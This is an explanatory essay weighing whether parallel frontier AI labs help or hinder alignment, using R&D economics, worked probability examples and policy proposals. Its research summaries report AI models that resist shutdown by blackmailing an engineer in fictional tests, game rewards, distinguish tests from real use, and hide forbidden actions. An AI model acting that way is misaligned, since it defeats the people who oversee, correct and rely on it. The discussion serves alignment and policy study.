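# Does parallel development by several labs make alignment breakthroughs more or less likely?

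## What the question asks

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, and of verifying that it does. As of late 2026, several companies are building the world's most capable AI systems in parallel, and each runs its own alignment research. They compete for customers, staff and computing power, and they publish only some of what they learn about alignment. People who study AI policy disagree about whether this arrangement makes a solution more or less likely, partly because they are comparing different things.

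### Alignment, and what would count as a breakthrough

Developers train modern AI models rather than writing out their behavior as rules. They train a neural network on an enormous body of text, then train it further by rewarding the responses they prefer, and they learn what the model will do mostly by testing it. This approach can fail in two ways. A model that behaved well in every training situation may behave differently in a new one, and its behavior during tests may not match its behavior in real use. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

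Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, sets a demanding standard for a solution: the AI must not go rogue even in situations where going rogue would work. Developers cannot safely test those situations, since a failure there is what they want to prevent, so good behavior has to carry over from cases where failure is harmless to cases where it isn't. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, called most current models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), but said he was still very worried about future ones.

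An alignment breakthrough is a method or finding that makes a class of AI systems reliably aligned where earlier methods failed. A fix for one model's bad behavior does not count, and neither does a technique that works only in tests.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a partial advance. In fictional dilemmas, Claude models, like models from other companies, sometimes did something flagrantly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to prevent a shutdown. The obvious remedy, training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which it turns down the bad option, only lowered Claude Sonnet 4's rate of misconduct from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also included reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of such data brought it to about 1%.

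More surprisingly, a dataset of conversations that looked nothing like the test did as well as the large set of dilemmas, though it was one twenty-eighth the size. In these conversations, a user faces the ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The model trained on them also did better in a broader audit of its behavior. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the team skipped the step where Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, misconduct rose to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right can work better than only showing it the action.

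That is real progress on a failure that worried people, but it is still some way from a breakthrough. Training directly on the test dilemmas lowered the score on the test without lowering misconduct in the separate audits, which made the remaining misalignment harder to detect. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe the better methods would stop a model from learning to game its rewards in training that encourages gaming, and they have no systematic evidence on how well the methods work as models grow. They write that aligning superintelligent AI is "still an unsolved problem".

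By December, Anthropic had more reasons for caution. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why the company's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks toward work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor the written reasoning may catch less. Lindsey gives Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example and notes that OpenAI has reported a similar decline for its GPT-6 Astra. Lindsey also cites incidents outside fictional tests in which AI systems attacked real people's computers or tried to hide that they had done something forbidden. The second half of the definition of alignment, being able to tell, may therefore be getting harder to meet.

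Narrower problems look more tractable. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents work on ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But these failures have public benchmarks, so an agent can check whether its fix works. Nobody has a comparable measure of how well a method supervises work that is too hard for people to judge, and a breakthrough would probably have to address such problems. Labs could therefore produce partial advances at a rising rate without getting closer to a breakthrough.

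### The frontier labs in late 2026

A frontier lab is an organization that trains AI models that match or nearly match the most capable ones of the day. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead, with Meta close to them on at least one measure. Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai are some months behind.

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On October 23, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied for first at 169, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. Google's early September release had scored 157, so the company had gained nine points in about six weeks. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, scored a record 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2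 Astra joined it at the top before the end of November, according to Hong in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Hong also found that neither model met Epoch's standard for an employee's work.

The ranking of models depends on the test. Lee showed in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed an older Claude model in software engineering, 164 to 167. In late October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Google's best model eight points behind the leader. Three weeks later, in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), a newer Google model scored 60, one point above Claude Opus 5.5 and behind only Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first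 on their own test.

Ordinary users rank the labs differently again. On the Arena website, people compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly digest of the results, had Google in the first three places in late November, Meta fourth and Fable 5.2 seventh. The best Chinese model came 22nd, but it was only 39 rating points behind the top model. Under the standard Elo formula, that gap means users would prefer the top model in about 56 of 100 direct comparisons.

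Harder tests separate the Chinese models more clearly from the leading closed models. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart place Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), about six or seven months behind the leading closed models. Computing power is even more unevenly distributed. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

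Lead time, meaning how long the front-runner could slow down before a rival caught up, therefore looks short. Among the three leading companies, it is probably weeks or a few months. This estimate relies on scores for released models, though, and the gaps between unreleased systems could be quite different.

### Three comparisons

People who argue about whether "more labs" would help often have different alternatives in mind.

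The first version of the question holds total resources fixed. For example, 1,000 alignment researchers with a set amount of compute could form four labs of 250 or one pooled project, a single organization that combines the compute, staff and findings of several labs. Total effort is the same either way, so any difference in results has to come from how the work is organized. Four labs might try a wider range of ideas, but they might also unknowingly repeat one another's failures, wait months to learn of one another's findings, or lack the compute for an experiment that the pooled project could run. The economics of parallel research deals mainly with this trade-off.

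A new lab that brings new resources adds to the total. If investors pay for a fifth lab with 250 additional researchers, more alignment work gets done even if splitting up the original 1,000 was a mistake. The fifth lab will also add capabilities research, and it is one more organization that could release a dangerous system. Actual cases tend to involve both splitting and new resources. When former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, they divided an existing group of researchers, but the company then raised its own money and hired many more. Anthropic's alignment papers are evidence that a well-funded additional lab can do useful work, but much weaker evidence that dividing a fixed group helps, because nobody can observe what the same people would have done at OpenAI with the same money.

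Several teams inside one organization can also make parallel attempts, but without commercial rivalry. *Teaching Claude Why* describes how researchers at Anthropic tried training on dilemmas, advice, documents about the constitution and fictional stories, and found that gains from different methods added up. Labs that didn't already know of those methods had to wait for Anthropic to publish them. Automated research could make it even easier to try many methods within one lab, since each of the agents that Chen and colleagues built can propose a method and train a model for about half an hour on a single chip.

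The value of trying many approaches justifies having many companies only if a single management would not keep funding approaches it believed to be wrong. This seems plausible, especially in a field where experts disagree about what the problem is, but it is a claim about institutions, and evidence that parallel attempts are useful does not establish it.

### Two yardsticks

The effect of parallel development also depends on whether the goal is for an alignment breakthrough to happen at all, or for it to happen and be adopted by developers before anyone deploys a dangerous system. A dangerous system here means one capable enough that its misalignment could cause a catastrophe. In May 2026 Kutasov and colleagues judged that models had not yet reached that level.

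Competing labs can have a higher chance of a breakthrough each year but a lower chance of one before a dangerous system is built. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pooled project has a 5% chance of a breakthrough each year and would build a dangerous system after ten years. Several competing labs, with more varied ideas, have a combined 8% chance each year, but competition brings the dangerous system forward to year five. If the yearly chance is *p*, the chance of at least one breakthrough in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*, which is about 40% for the pooled project and 34% for the competing labs.

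| | Pooled project | Several labs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a breakthrough each year | 5% | 8% |
| Years until a dangerous system | 10 | 5 |
| Chance of a breakthrough within 20 years, ignoring the danger | 64% | 81% |
| Chance of a breakthrough before the dangerous system | 40% | 34% |

Several labs are clearly more likely than one lab to produce a breakthrough eventually, but less likely to produce one before the dangerous system arrives. They would be as likely as one lab to meet that deadline if the system took a little over six years to arrive instead of five.

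A breakthrough at one lab doesn't help align a rival's model until the rival uses it. If there is a four-in-five chance that all the competing labs adopt a breakthrough in time, their 34% chance falls to 27%, and they need more than eight years to match a pooled project that is certain to use its own discovery.

The example depends heavily on the assumption that competition changes the date. If something else determines the date, such as the supply of chips or a foreign rival that neither arrangement would slow down, both columns get the same number of years, and several labs do better on both measures unless adoption is poor. Judging which arrangement is better therefore requires estimating how each affects both the date and the quality of the research.

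People who favor parallel development think independent labs will try different approaches, which makes it more likely that one will find something that works. Supporters of a single pooled project think competing labs duplicate work, withhold findings and push each other to move too fast, and that one organization could direct the same resources better. Others think the number of labs matters less than the time available, and want to slow the development of the most capable systems so that alignment research can catch up.

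## The case for several labs

The argument for parallel development begins with a probability calculation. Suppose several labs try to solve alignment before a deadline, each with the same chance *p* of succeeding. Each lab then fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, so that one lab's failure doesn't make another's more likely, all *N* labs fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. This is the earlier formula for the chance of a breakthrough over several years, with labs in place of years.

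If each lab independently has a 20% chance of a breakthrough, the chance that at least one succeeds is 36% with two labs, 59% with four and 83% with eight. The second lab adds 16 percentage points, but the eighth adds only four. So even if the assumptions hold, the calculation is a much better argument for several labs than for dozens.

It also assumes that every new lab is as capable as the first, which is plausible only if the new lab brings its own money and staff. Dividing an existing group is harder to justify. Suppose a single project with 1,000 researchers would have a 40% chance of success, and four labs of 250 would each have a quarter of that, or 10%. The chance that at least one of the four succeeds would be only 34%, because sometimes more than one would succeed when one would have been enough. To match the single project, each lab would need about a 12% chance.

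Twelve percent is what each lab would have if all 1,000 researchers worked independently, in which case it wouldn't matter who employed them. Splitting up a fixed group therefore helps mainly if people under one management are more likely to fail together than people at separate companies, perhaps because colleagues share assumptions or because the same few executives choose what to fund.

### Nelson's fighter planes

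Economists worked out much of the theory of parallel research in the 1950s and 1960s, often with weapons in mind. Richard Nelson published an influential example in 1961, after working at the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force. Scherer (2011) retells and corrects it in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*.

The Air Force wants a new fighter plane and has several designs to choose from. Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months and reveals whether the design is good or poor. Finishing a good design takes another $50 million and 20 months, while finishing a poor one takes $100 million and 50 months. Each design has a 0.4 chance of being good. After the tests, the Air Force finishes a good design if it has found one and a poor one otherwise.

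With one prototype, the expected cost in millions of dollars is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = 90, and the expected time is 20 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 58 months. With two prototypes, the chance that both designs are poor is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The expected cost falls to 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = 88, and the expected time falls to 50.8 months. The second prototype more than pays for itself because the Air Force is less likely to end up with a poor design.

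A third prototype saves more time but costs more, so whether it is worth building depends on how much the time is worth. Nelson assumed that the Air Force would pay $1 million to save a month, and at that price three prototypes are the best choice.

Nelson compared only plans in which the Air Force builds all its prototypes at once. Scherer points out that the Air Force could instead build one, then drop it and build another if the design is poor. If the Air Force gives itself three tries and finishes the third design whatever its quality, the expected cost is $80.4 million, lower than for any of the parallel plans. Forty percent of the time the first design is good, and the Air Force doesn't have to pay for another prototype. But this serial plan takes 65.7 months.

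| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time | Total if each month costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

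Among these plans, the serial one is best if saving a month is worth less than about $500,000. Above that, the Air Force should build prototypes in parallel. Parallel work mostly saves time, and people who think a dangerous AI system could arrive within a few years value each month very highly.

Real projects were less predictable than the example. Klein (1962), in *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, drew on about fifty RAND case studies, most of them military. Of six fighter projects, four ended up with different engines than planned, and five needed extensive airframe changes. Only one plane kept both its planned technology and its planned role, and by then another fighter, begun for a different purpose, could do the job about as well. Klein contrasts this with building a bridge, where engineers know enough at the start to choose a design and expect it to work.

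People who favor several labs point out that no theory reliably predicts which training method will make a model behave well in new situations. For instance, it would have been hard to guess how well Anthropic's training on a small set of advice conversations would work. If experts can't tell in advance which method will work best, it makes sense to try several.

### When parallel attempts pay

Suppose that each attempt costs *c* and independently succeeds with probability *p*, and that success is worth *B*. The *N*th parallel attempt makes a difference only if it succeeds and all the others fail, which happens with probability *p*(1 − *p*)^(*N*−1). It is worth running if *B* times that probability is more than *c*. More attempts are justified when success is worth more. Lower odds per attempt also justify more attempts, up to a point, because the other attempts are more likely to leave the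 problem unsolved.

Scherer's simulations follow this pattern. In one set, each attempt costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success. If success is worth $7,500 a year or less, no plan makes a profit. At $25,000 a year, the best plan that does everything in the first year runs 108 attempts and has a 66% chance of success. Scherer then allows a second round, which goes ahead only if the first fails. The best two-round plan runs up to 174 attempts, has an 83% chance of success and takes 1.4 years on average. With four rounds, the chance rises to 93% and the average time to 1.9 years. A mixture of parallel and serial work is most profitable, and most of the extra profit comes from adding the second round.

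Those simulations leave out learning. Scherer finds that the case for running projects one at a time gets stronger when researchers learn things from a failed attempt that make the next one more likely to succeed. It gets weaker if researchers on parallel projects can learn from each other, or if a second success is still useful after the first.

Two features of alignment clearly favor parallel work. A solution would be enormously valuable, and any single approach seems likely to fail. Additional successes are probably useful too, since Anthropic found that the gains from its different training methods added up. But alignment researchers also learn a great deal from failures, which favors serial work. The deadline limits how many rounds of serial work are possible. A team that needs a year per round can run five in five years, while AI agents that can test a training method in half an hour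 can run far more, at least on problems where an automatic test can score the result.

Competing labs can in principle try different approaches in the same year, read one another's papers and start the next year from a better position. In the most favorable version of the case, the field works this way.

### Why separate companies

A single organization can also make parallel attempts. Thomas Edison reportedly tested 1,600 materials for lamp filaments, and DuPont synthesized 81 compounds in the search that led to nylon. The US atomic bomb program supported several ways of making its fuel under one sponsor.

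Scherer gives a reason to think a single organization would try too few approaches. In another simulation, each research project is a dart thrown at random at a board of 100 prizes. A few prizes are far larger than the rest, and hitting the same prize twice adds nothing. With 100 throws, about 36 land on prizes an earlier dart hit. Scherer warns that the overlap could be worse if one organization runs all the projects and favors certain broad technical approaches.

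Economists who study competition have come to similar conclusions. In *The road not taken*, Letina (2016) models firms that choose which research projects to pursue, and finds that more intense competition increases the variety of projects, while a merger reduces both variety and duplication.

*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) adds evidence from 9,661 real software contests. When more people entered, each had less reason to work hard, but somebody was more likely to find an exceptional solution. Boudreau and colleagues found that the better odds outweighed the lost effort on highly uncertain problems, and that the reverse was true on more predictable ones. Software contests have clear scores and modest stakes, so they are a loose guide to alignment, but alignment surely belongs among the uncertain problems.

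The leaders of a pooled AI project might be confidently wrong. Researchers disagree about how hard alignment is and which methods will still work on much more capable models. In a pooled project, one leadership would decide which approaches got computing power. Suppose each leadership has a 40% chance of backing an approach that works. The chance that nobody backs one is then 60% with a single project, but 8% with five labs whose leaders judge independently. One lab's success might be enough to change what the others do, because they could no longer tell governments or customers that a safer method was impractical.

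Separate companies also let dissenters pursue their ideas elsewhere. A researcher whose idea Google turns down can take it to Anthropic, or start a company, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI. Over time, each lab attracts people who share its outlook, and the labs develop different research cultures. The leaders of a pooled project could set up rival teams, but they could also shut them down.

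Competitors also have a reason to check one another's claims. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers the effects of merging US projects to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Rival projects have an incentive to scrutinize each other's systems and to publish safety research so that they look more responsible. With only one project, fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose malpractice.

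Some of this checking already happens. Anthropic's researchers have run tests for blackmail on other companies' models as well as on Claude. But a rival can normally test only what a company has released. It can't inspect the company's training data or internal models, and it has an interest in making a competitor look bad. Forethought leans against a single project, though it calls the overall effect very unclear. Its main objection is the concentration of power, not any loss to alignment research.

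One company could also produce more variety than it does now. *A Thousand AI Constitutions*, from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that every frontier lab should build many AIs from many different constitutions, partly to reduce risk. That would be a cheap way to diversify the values that developers try to instill. It wouldn't help much if the method of instilling them failed, since all the AIs from one lab would probably have the same problem. A lab's leaders are less likely to pay for work that assumes their whole approach is mistaken, so the case for separate companies is stronger for that kind of work.

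### Playing misaligned AIs against each other

Another argument for having many labs is that they could benefit users even if none of them solves alignment. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a user could get the benefits of an aligned AI from several AIs that are each misaligned in a different way.

One of their examples is a doctor who consults medical AIs with ties to drug companies. Each AI gives weight to the patient's recovery but also favors its own company's drug. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drug A is worth 6 to the patient and drug B is worth 5. Company A's AI scores them 8 and 3, and company B's AI scores them 4 and 7. Neither AI shares the doctor's values, and company B's would recommend the wrong drug. But their scores average 6 for drug A and 5 for drug B, which matches the doctor's values.

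Competition lets the doctor benefit from this. If company B's AI misleads the doctor into prescribing B, company A gains by offering an AI that gives honest advice, and the doctor will switch to it. When a patient does need B, company B has the same motive to offer honest advice.

Collina and colleagues generalize the idea. They describe the user and each AI by a utility function, which assigns a score to every combination of the user's action and the state of the world. Their key assumption is that some weighted average of the AIs' utility functions, with no negative weights, is within a small error ε of the user's own, apart from a constant. This means the user's function lies near the convex hull of the AIs' functions, the set of all such averages. The user doesn't have to know the weights.

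Each provider then commits to a way of answering questions, and the user makes the best use of what they offer. In equilibrium, no provider can do better by changing only its own AI, so none would gain by making it behave like a perfectly aligned AI. The weighted average of the providers' utilities therefore wouldn't rise with such a switch. Because that average nearly matches the user's utility, the user could gain at most 2ε from the switch, and must already be doing almost as well as with a perfectly aligned AI.

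The proof holds if a perfectly aligned AI could lead the user to the best available decision, or if the user evaluates all the AIs and then picks one. Collina and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, with additional error terms, for users who sometimes choose badly.

They also tested whether a good weighted average is likely to exist. In one experiment, they asked a language model to judge 1,000 ethical scenarios as an ordinary person with common sense and treated its answers as the user's values. They had a model rephrase the instruction in 100 ways and treated each version as a slightly misaligned AI. The best weighted average had about 52% less squared error than the best single version. In a second experiment, which used real viewers' average movie ratings as the target, the reduction was 71% to 75%, depending on how they constrained the weights. An unweighted average did worse on the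 movies than the best single version, so the weights matter. In a third experiment, weighted combinations of nine language models came closer to individual Americans' survey answers than the best single model did.

Collina and colleagues simulated markets with up to six AIs. The user generally did better as more AIs entered, and in most cases adding a second AI brought a significant gain. That suggests a few labs might be enough.

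The experiments give the assumption only limited support. The hundred misaligned AIs were all one company's model, given different wordings of the same instruction, so a single lab could produce that kind of variety. Averaging also can't remove a bias that all the AIs share. If both drug companies profit whenever the doctor prescribes something, neither company's AI will recommend prescribing nothing.

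More seriously, the AIs in this model affect the world only by advising the user, so the model doesn't cover an AI that breaks into other computers or resists a shutdown. It also doesn't cover AIs that collude, because its definition of equilibrium considers only one provider's change at a time. Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylized and note that it assumes users draw the right conclusions from what the AIs tell them. Competition may well protect people from slanted advice, but much less from a system that can act without anyone's permission.

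According to King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development*, Hector Zenil and colleagues argue that nobody can guarantee perfect alignment in a sufficiently general AI, and recommend an ecosystem of AIs with different goals and values in which no single system dominates. The partly aligned AIs would need to restrain the others reliably, and having many companies doesn't by itself ensure that.

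### The economists' objection

A market can also produce too many attempts. Tandon (1983), in *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research*, accepts that uncertainty justifies some duplication, because duplication raises the chance of success. But competing firms may duplicate much more than uncertainty justifies.

Too many firms may enter a race because part of what a new entrant expects to win comes at its rivals' expense. Suppose a discovery is worth $100 million, and each firm makes one attempt that costs $10 million and has a 20% chance of success. If several firms succeed, one of them at random gets the whole prize. The fourth attempt adds $10.2 million of expected value, slightly more than it costs. The fifth adds only $8.2 million, so four is the best number. But a fifth firm would expect to win $13.4 million, so it enters, and firms keep entering until there are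 eight. Going from four firms to eight raises the chance of a discovery from 59% to 83%, but the extra attempts cost $40 million and add only about $24 million in expected value.

Supporters of several labs can answer that the winner of an alignment race would capture only a small part of the benefit. Scherer makes the general point that when an invention is worth more to society than to its inventor, the socially best number of attempts is higher than the most profitable number. In the example, if the discovery is worth $100 million to the winner and $250 million to society, eight firms is exactly right. If it is worth $1 billion to society, the best number is fourteen. A method that prevented a catastrophe would benefit nearly everyone, including people who never paid for an AI product. Free entry is therefore more likely to produce too little alignment research than too much.

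In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) recommended parallel development when the Air Force wanted a large advance, was very unsure which design was best, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the complete system. An alignment experiment can be cheap in this sense, but an additional frontier lab is not. It needs its own chips, staff and models, and it spends most of its money duplicating what other companies can already do. Nobody founds a frontier lab just to do alignment research. Investors fund it because they expect to sell AI, so the public gets the alignment research at little direct cost, but also gets another company pushing capabilities forward.

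Competition also affects which problems people work on. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) find that firms in competitive markets put too many resources into the research problems with the highest returns and tackle them too soon. For AI companies, these might be the failures that customers notice, such as flattery or agents that cheat on their tasks. Supervising an AI whose work is too hard for people to judge may matter more in the long run, but it does less for short-term sales. Several labs could therefore all neglect the same problem.

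### What the case depends on

Nelson's example has several features that make parallel work worthwhile, and alignment may lack some of them. One is that the prototypes succeed or fail independently. If two designs shared the same crucial part, so that both were good or both poor, the second prototype would cost $10 million and save no time. The expected cost would be $100 million instead of $88 million, and the project would take 58 months, the same as with one prototype. Frontier labs train similar kinds of models with similar methods, so their attempts are surely correlated to some extent.

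The Air Force also has to be able to tell good designs from poor ones. If flight tests didn't show the difference, the second prototype would again be a waste of $10 million. Klein notes that planners benefit from keeping their options open only if they can learn a lot before they have spent most of the money. If they have to finish a system to find out how good it is, they may as well choose their favorite at the start.

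False success is a serious problem for alignment, because a model that passes every test may still behave badly when the stakes are real. Having more labs creates more chances for it. If four labs all have methods that don't work, and each has an independent 10% chance of passing its own tests anyway, there is a 34% chance that at least one will believe it has succeeded.

Nelson's Air Force owns all the prototypes, so it can finish the best design and scrap the rest. Nobody has that authority over competing AI companies, so each decides for itself whether to adopt a rival's discovery. The companies also need to hear about each other's failures, but they might not. Akcigit and Liu (2011) show in *The Role of Information in Competitive Experimentation* that a company benefits when its competitors work in the wrong direction, so it keeps its dead ends secret and other companies waste time and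 money on them.

Finally, a poor prototype costs the Air Force $10 million, and the Air Force never has to fly it again. But a frontier lab whose alignment method fails has still built a frontier model. The lab may not know that the method has failed, and it has customers waiting for the model. If the model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, another lab's success may not make up for the failure.

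## The case for one project, or for more time

Some people doubt that several labs help, because a single project could do the same research better and with less pressure to hurry. Others think the number of projects hardly matters, because part of the work takes years of thought that nobody can divide among more people.

### What pooling would buy

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each use a great deal of computing power to build similarly capable models. A merged project would need only one such series of models, so it could use some of the computing power it saved for larger safety experiments. Its researchers could also see every result the day it came in, including the failures that competing companies keep to themselves.

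A single project could still try several approaches, and it could drop bad ones faster. Suppose it splits 1,000 researchers into four teams of 250, and after a year three of the approaches have clearly failed. It can move those 750 people onto the fourth. If they worked at separate companies, they would have to wait for the successful company to publish its method and then make it work on their own models.

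The bigger attraction of a merger is the extra time it could allow for safety work. The three leading labs are only weeks apart, so one that stopped for half a year to fix a safety problem would fall behind the others. If they merged, their nearest rivals would be the Chinese labs, and their lead could grow from weeks to roughly half a year without anyone working faster.

Forethought, which compared one Western project with several, notes that pooling compute might also speed up American development. That could make the race less intense, because a project with a bigger lead would have more room to slow down later, between human-level AI and superintelligence, when Forethought thinks safety work is particularly valuable.

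How much time a merged project gains depends on how China responds. In an example with invented dates, separate American labs could build a dangerous system in year 4, and China could build one in year 5. None of the American labs can wait, because the others are weeks behind. A merged project could build the system in year 3, but it waits until China is about to catch up. If China carries on as before, the project has two years. If the merger prompts China to pool its own labs and arrive in the middle of year 3, the project has only six months.

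| | Separate US labs | One US project, China unchanged | One US project, China speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US can build a dangerous system | Year 4 | Year 3 | Year 3 |
| China can build one | Year 5 | Year 5 | Year 3.5 |
| Time the US can hold back | Almost none | 2 years | 6 months |
| First dangerous system | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 3.5 |

In the first case, the merger delays the first dangerous system by a year. In the second, it brings the system forward by six months, although researchers get those last six months to study nearly dangerous models.

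### Why Forethought leans against it

Forethought expects a merger to reduce racing among Western labs, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can race each other, and regulation could slow down separate labs. Competition also gives labs some reasons to be safer.

A single American project could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. China might centralize too, possibly more efficiently, or it might try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan. The American project might not be as fast as its combined compute suggests, because it would probably be more bureaucratic and less innovative. If the government had created the project to beat China, a pause would be hard to defend politically, even with a comfortable lead. Forethought is also unsure about security, because a single project would be harder to steal from but a more tempting target.

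The paper argues much more confidently that a merger would concentrate power. The merged project would have no Western competitor with similar technology, and less reason than a competing company to sell its best systems to everyone else. It would also be closer to the government, because it wouldn't have to share the president's attention with other projects. A small group inside the project could more easily keep the most advanced AI for itself, or secretly train it to be loyal to the group, because few outsiders would have the expertise to notice. At worst, the group could use the AI to seize permanent control of the country.

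Good rules would help. The project could let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, and the law could forbid it to lobby or buy media companies. But Forethought points out that these would be policies, which the project's leaders could reverse once they were powerful enough. A company with competitors, by contrast, has to keep selling useful products to survive.

Besides worrying about power, Forethought thinks a merger would probably intensify the race with China and wouldn't do much to prevent an AI takeover. It also expects that regulation could limit the harm from racing among Western companies. Its best guess is therefore that centralizing would be bad on balance.

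Concentrated power is a reason to oppose a single project even if that project would be the most likely to solve alignment. Forethought says its guess that a single project would be worse could be wrong if a takeover by misaligned AI is likely enough to outweigh the danger of concentrated power. It puts the risk from misalignment below 10%. Someone who puts that risk at 50% could agree with Forethought about every effect of a merger and still favor one.

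Forethought also says it could be wrong about China, which might not have enough compute to respond. The large American lead in compute makes this a serious possibility. But Chinese labs have stayed within months of the leaders with a much smaller share of compute, so pooling it might help them a good deal.

Forethought doubts that a merger of AI projects is inevitable, though some people expect one and so want to plan it well now. Rising training costs will push some companies out, but if advanced AI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs. Antitrust law also discourages monopolies. If one company seemed likely to leave the others far behind, a government could make it sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. A government that wants close control over AI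 for national security can use contracts, as it does with weapons manufacturers.

Bad management is a further worry, since merging the labs makes the outcome depend on how well one project is run. A badly run project would take longer to build a dangerous system, which is an advantage for alignment. But its safety research would also be slower, and foreign rivals would have longer to catch up.

### Designs in between

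Forethought thinks having a good version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. It suggests a central project that does only safety testing and pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The project would have to provide private companies with models nearly as good as its best, and the companies would train these further and sell access to them.

This would end the domestic race to pretrain ever larger models but keep some variety in alignment research. The methods in *Teaching Claude Why*, for instance, belong to the later stages of training, where each company could still try its own. But all the companies would start from the same few models, so they would all inherit any hidden flaw from pretraining.

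Separate labs could also keep pretraining their own models but ask a central body for permission before training a significantly more capable one. Forethought offers this as a way to govern several projects without merging them. It would give alignment researchers more time only if the body were willing to refuse permission.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a larger institution, modeled on Intelsat, which began as a partnership of governments to run communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, and the project would hire one or more companies to do the work. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win ordinary decisions alone, but deploying a model would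 require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

The author wants the project to have at least a temporary monopoly, largely so that it can slow down when AI starts to improve very quickly. Even pauses of a few months at a time could be extremely valuable. The project could hire several companies, which might keep some of the variety that people value in separate labs. But the author worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and concentrated power. The author has also become more hesitant since writing the proposal, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve alignment.

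A more modest option is to pool only the alignment research. The proposal mentions this in passing as a "CERN" for AI safety, after the European physics laboratory shared by many countries. Companies would still compete to sell AI, but a joint institute would employ many of the alignment researchers and give its results to everyone. That would reduce duplication and spread discoveries faster without creating a monopoly on advanced AI. However, the institute wouldn't slow the companies down, and it would need access to their best unreleased models, which they have obvious reasons to refuse.

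### Work that more people can't hurry

A merger, an institute and a fifth lab are all ways of organizing researchers, but Nate Soares (2022) argues in *A note about differential technological development* that the scarcest resource is serial time, the years it takes to do work in which each step depends on the one before.

In a simplified example from Soares, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that different people work on at the same time. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people are available. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Anything that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it completes all 900 person-years of the divisible work.

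In this example, 40 people could finish everything in 25 years, with four working on the long pieces while the other 36 did five short pieces each. Forty thousand people couldn't finish any sooner, because the long pieces would still take 25 years. If no lab can finish before the deadline, *p* is zero in the formula for parallel attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, and the chance of success is zero for any number of labs.

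Soares thinks the work of observing how existing models behave is fairly easy to divide among researchers. With good tools for looking inside an AI, a large number of them could study how it thinks. Working out the right concepts for understanding minds and goals is much harder to divide. Soares compares it to Einstein's general relativity, which needed someone to spend years rethinking the basic ideas. Sometimes a field needs a new generation, trained on a flawed framework but young enough to replace it. If alignment needs three such changes, Soares doubts that five years would be enough, however many talented people worked on it.

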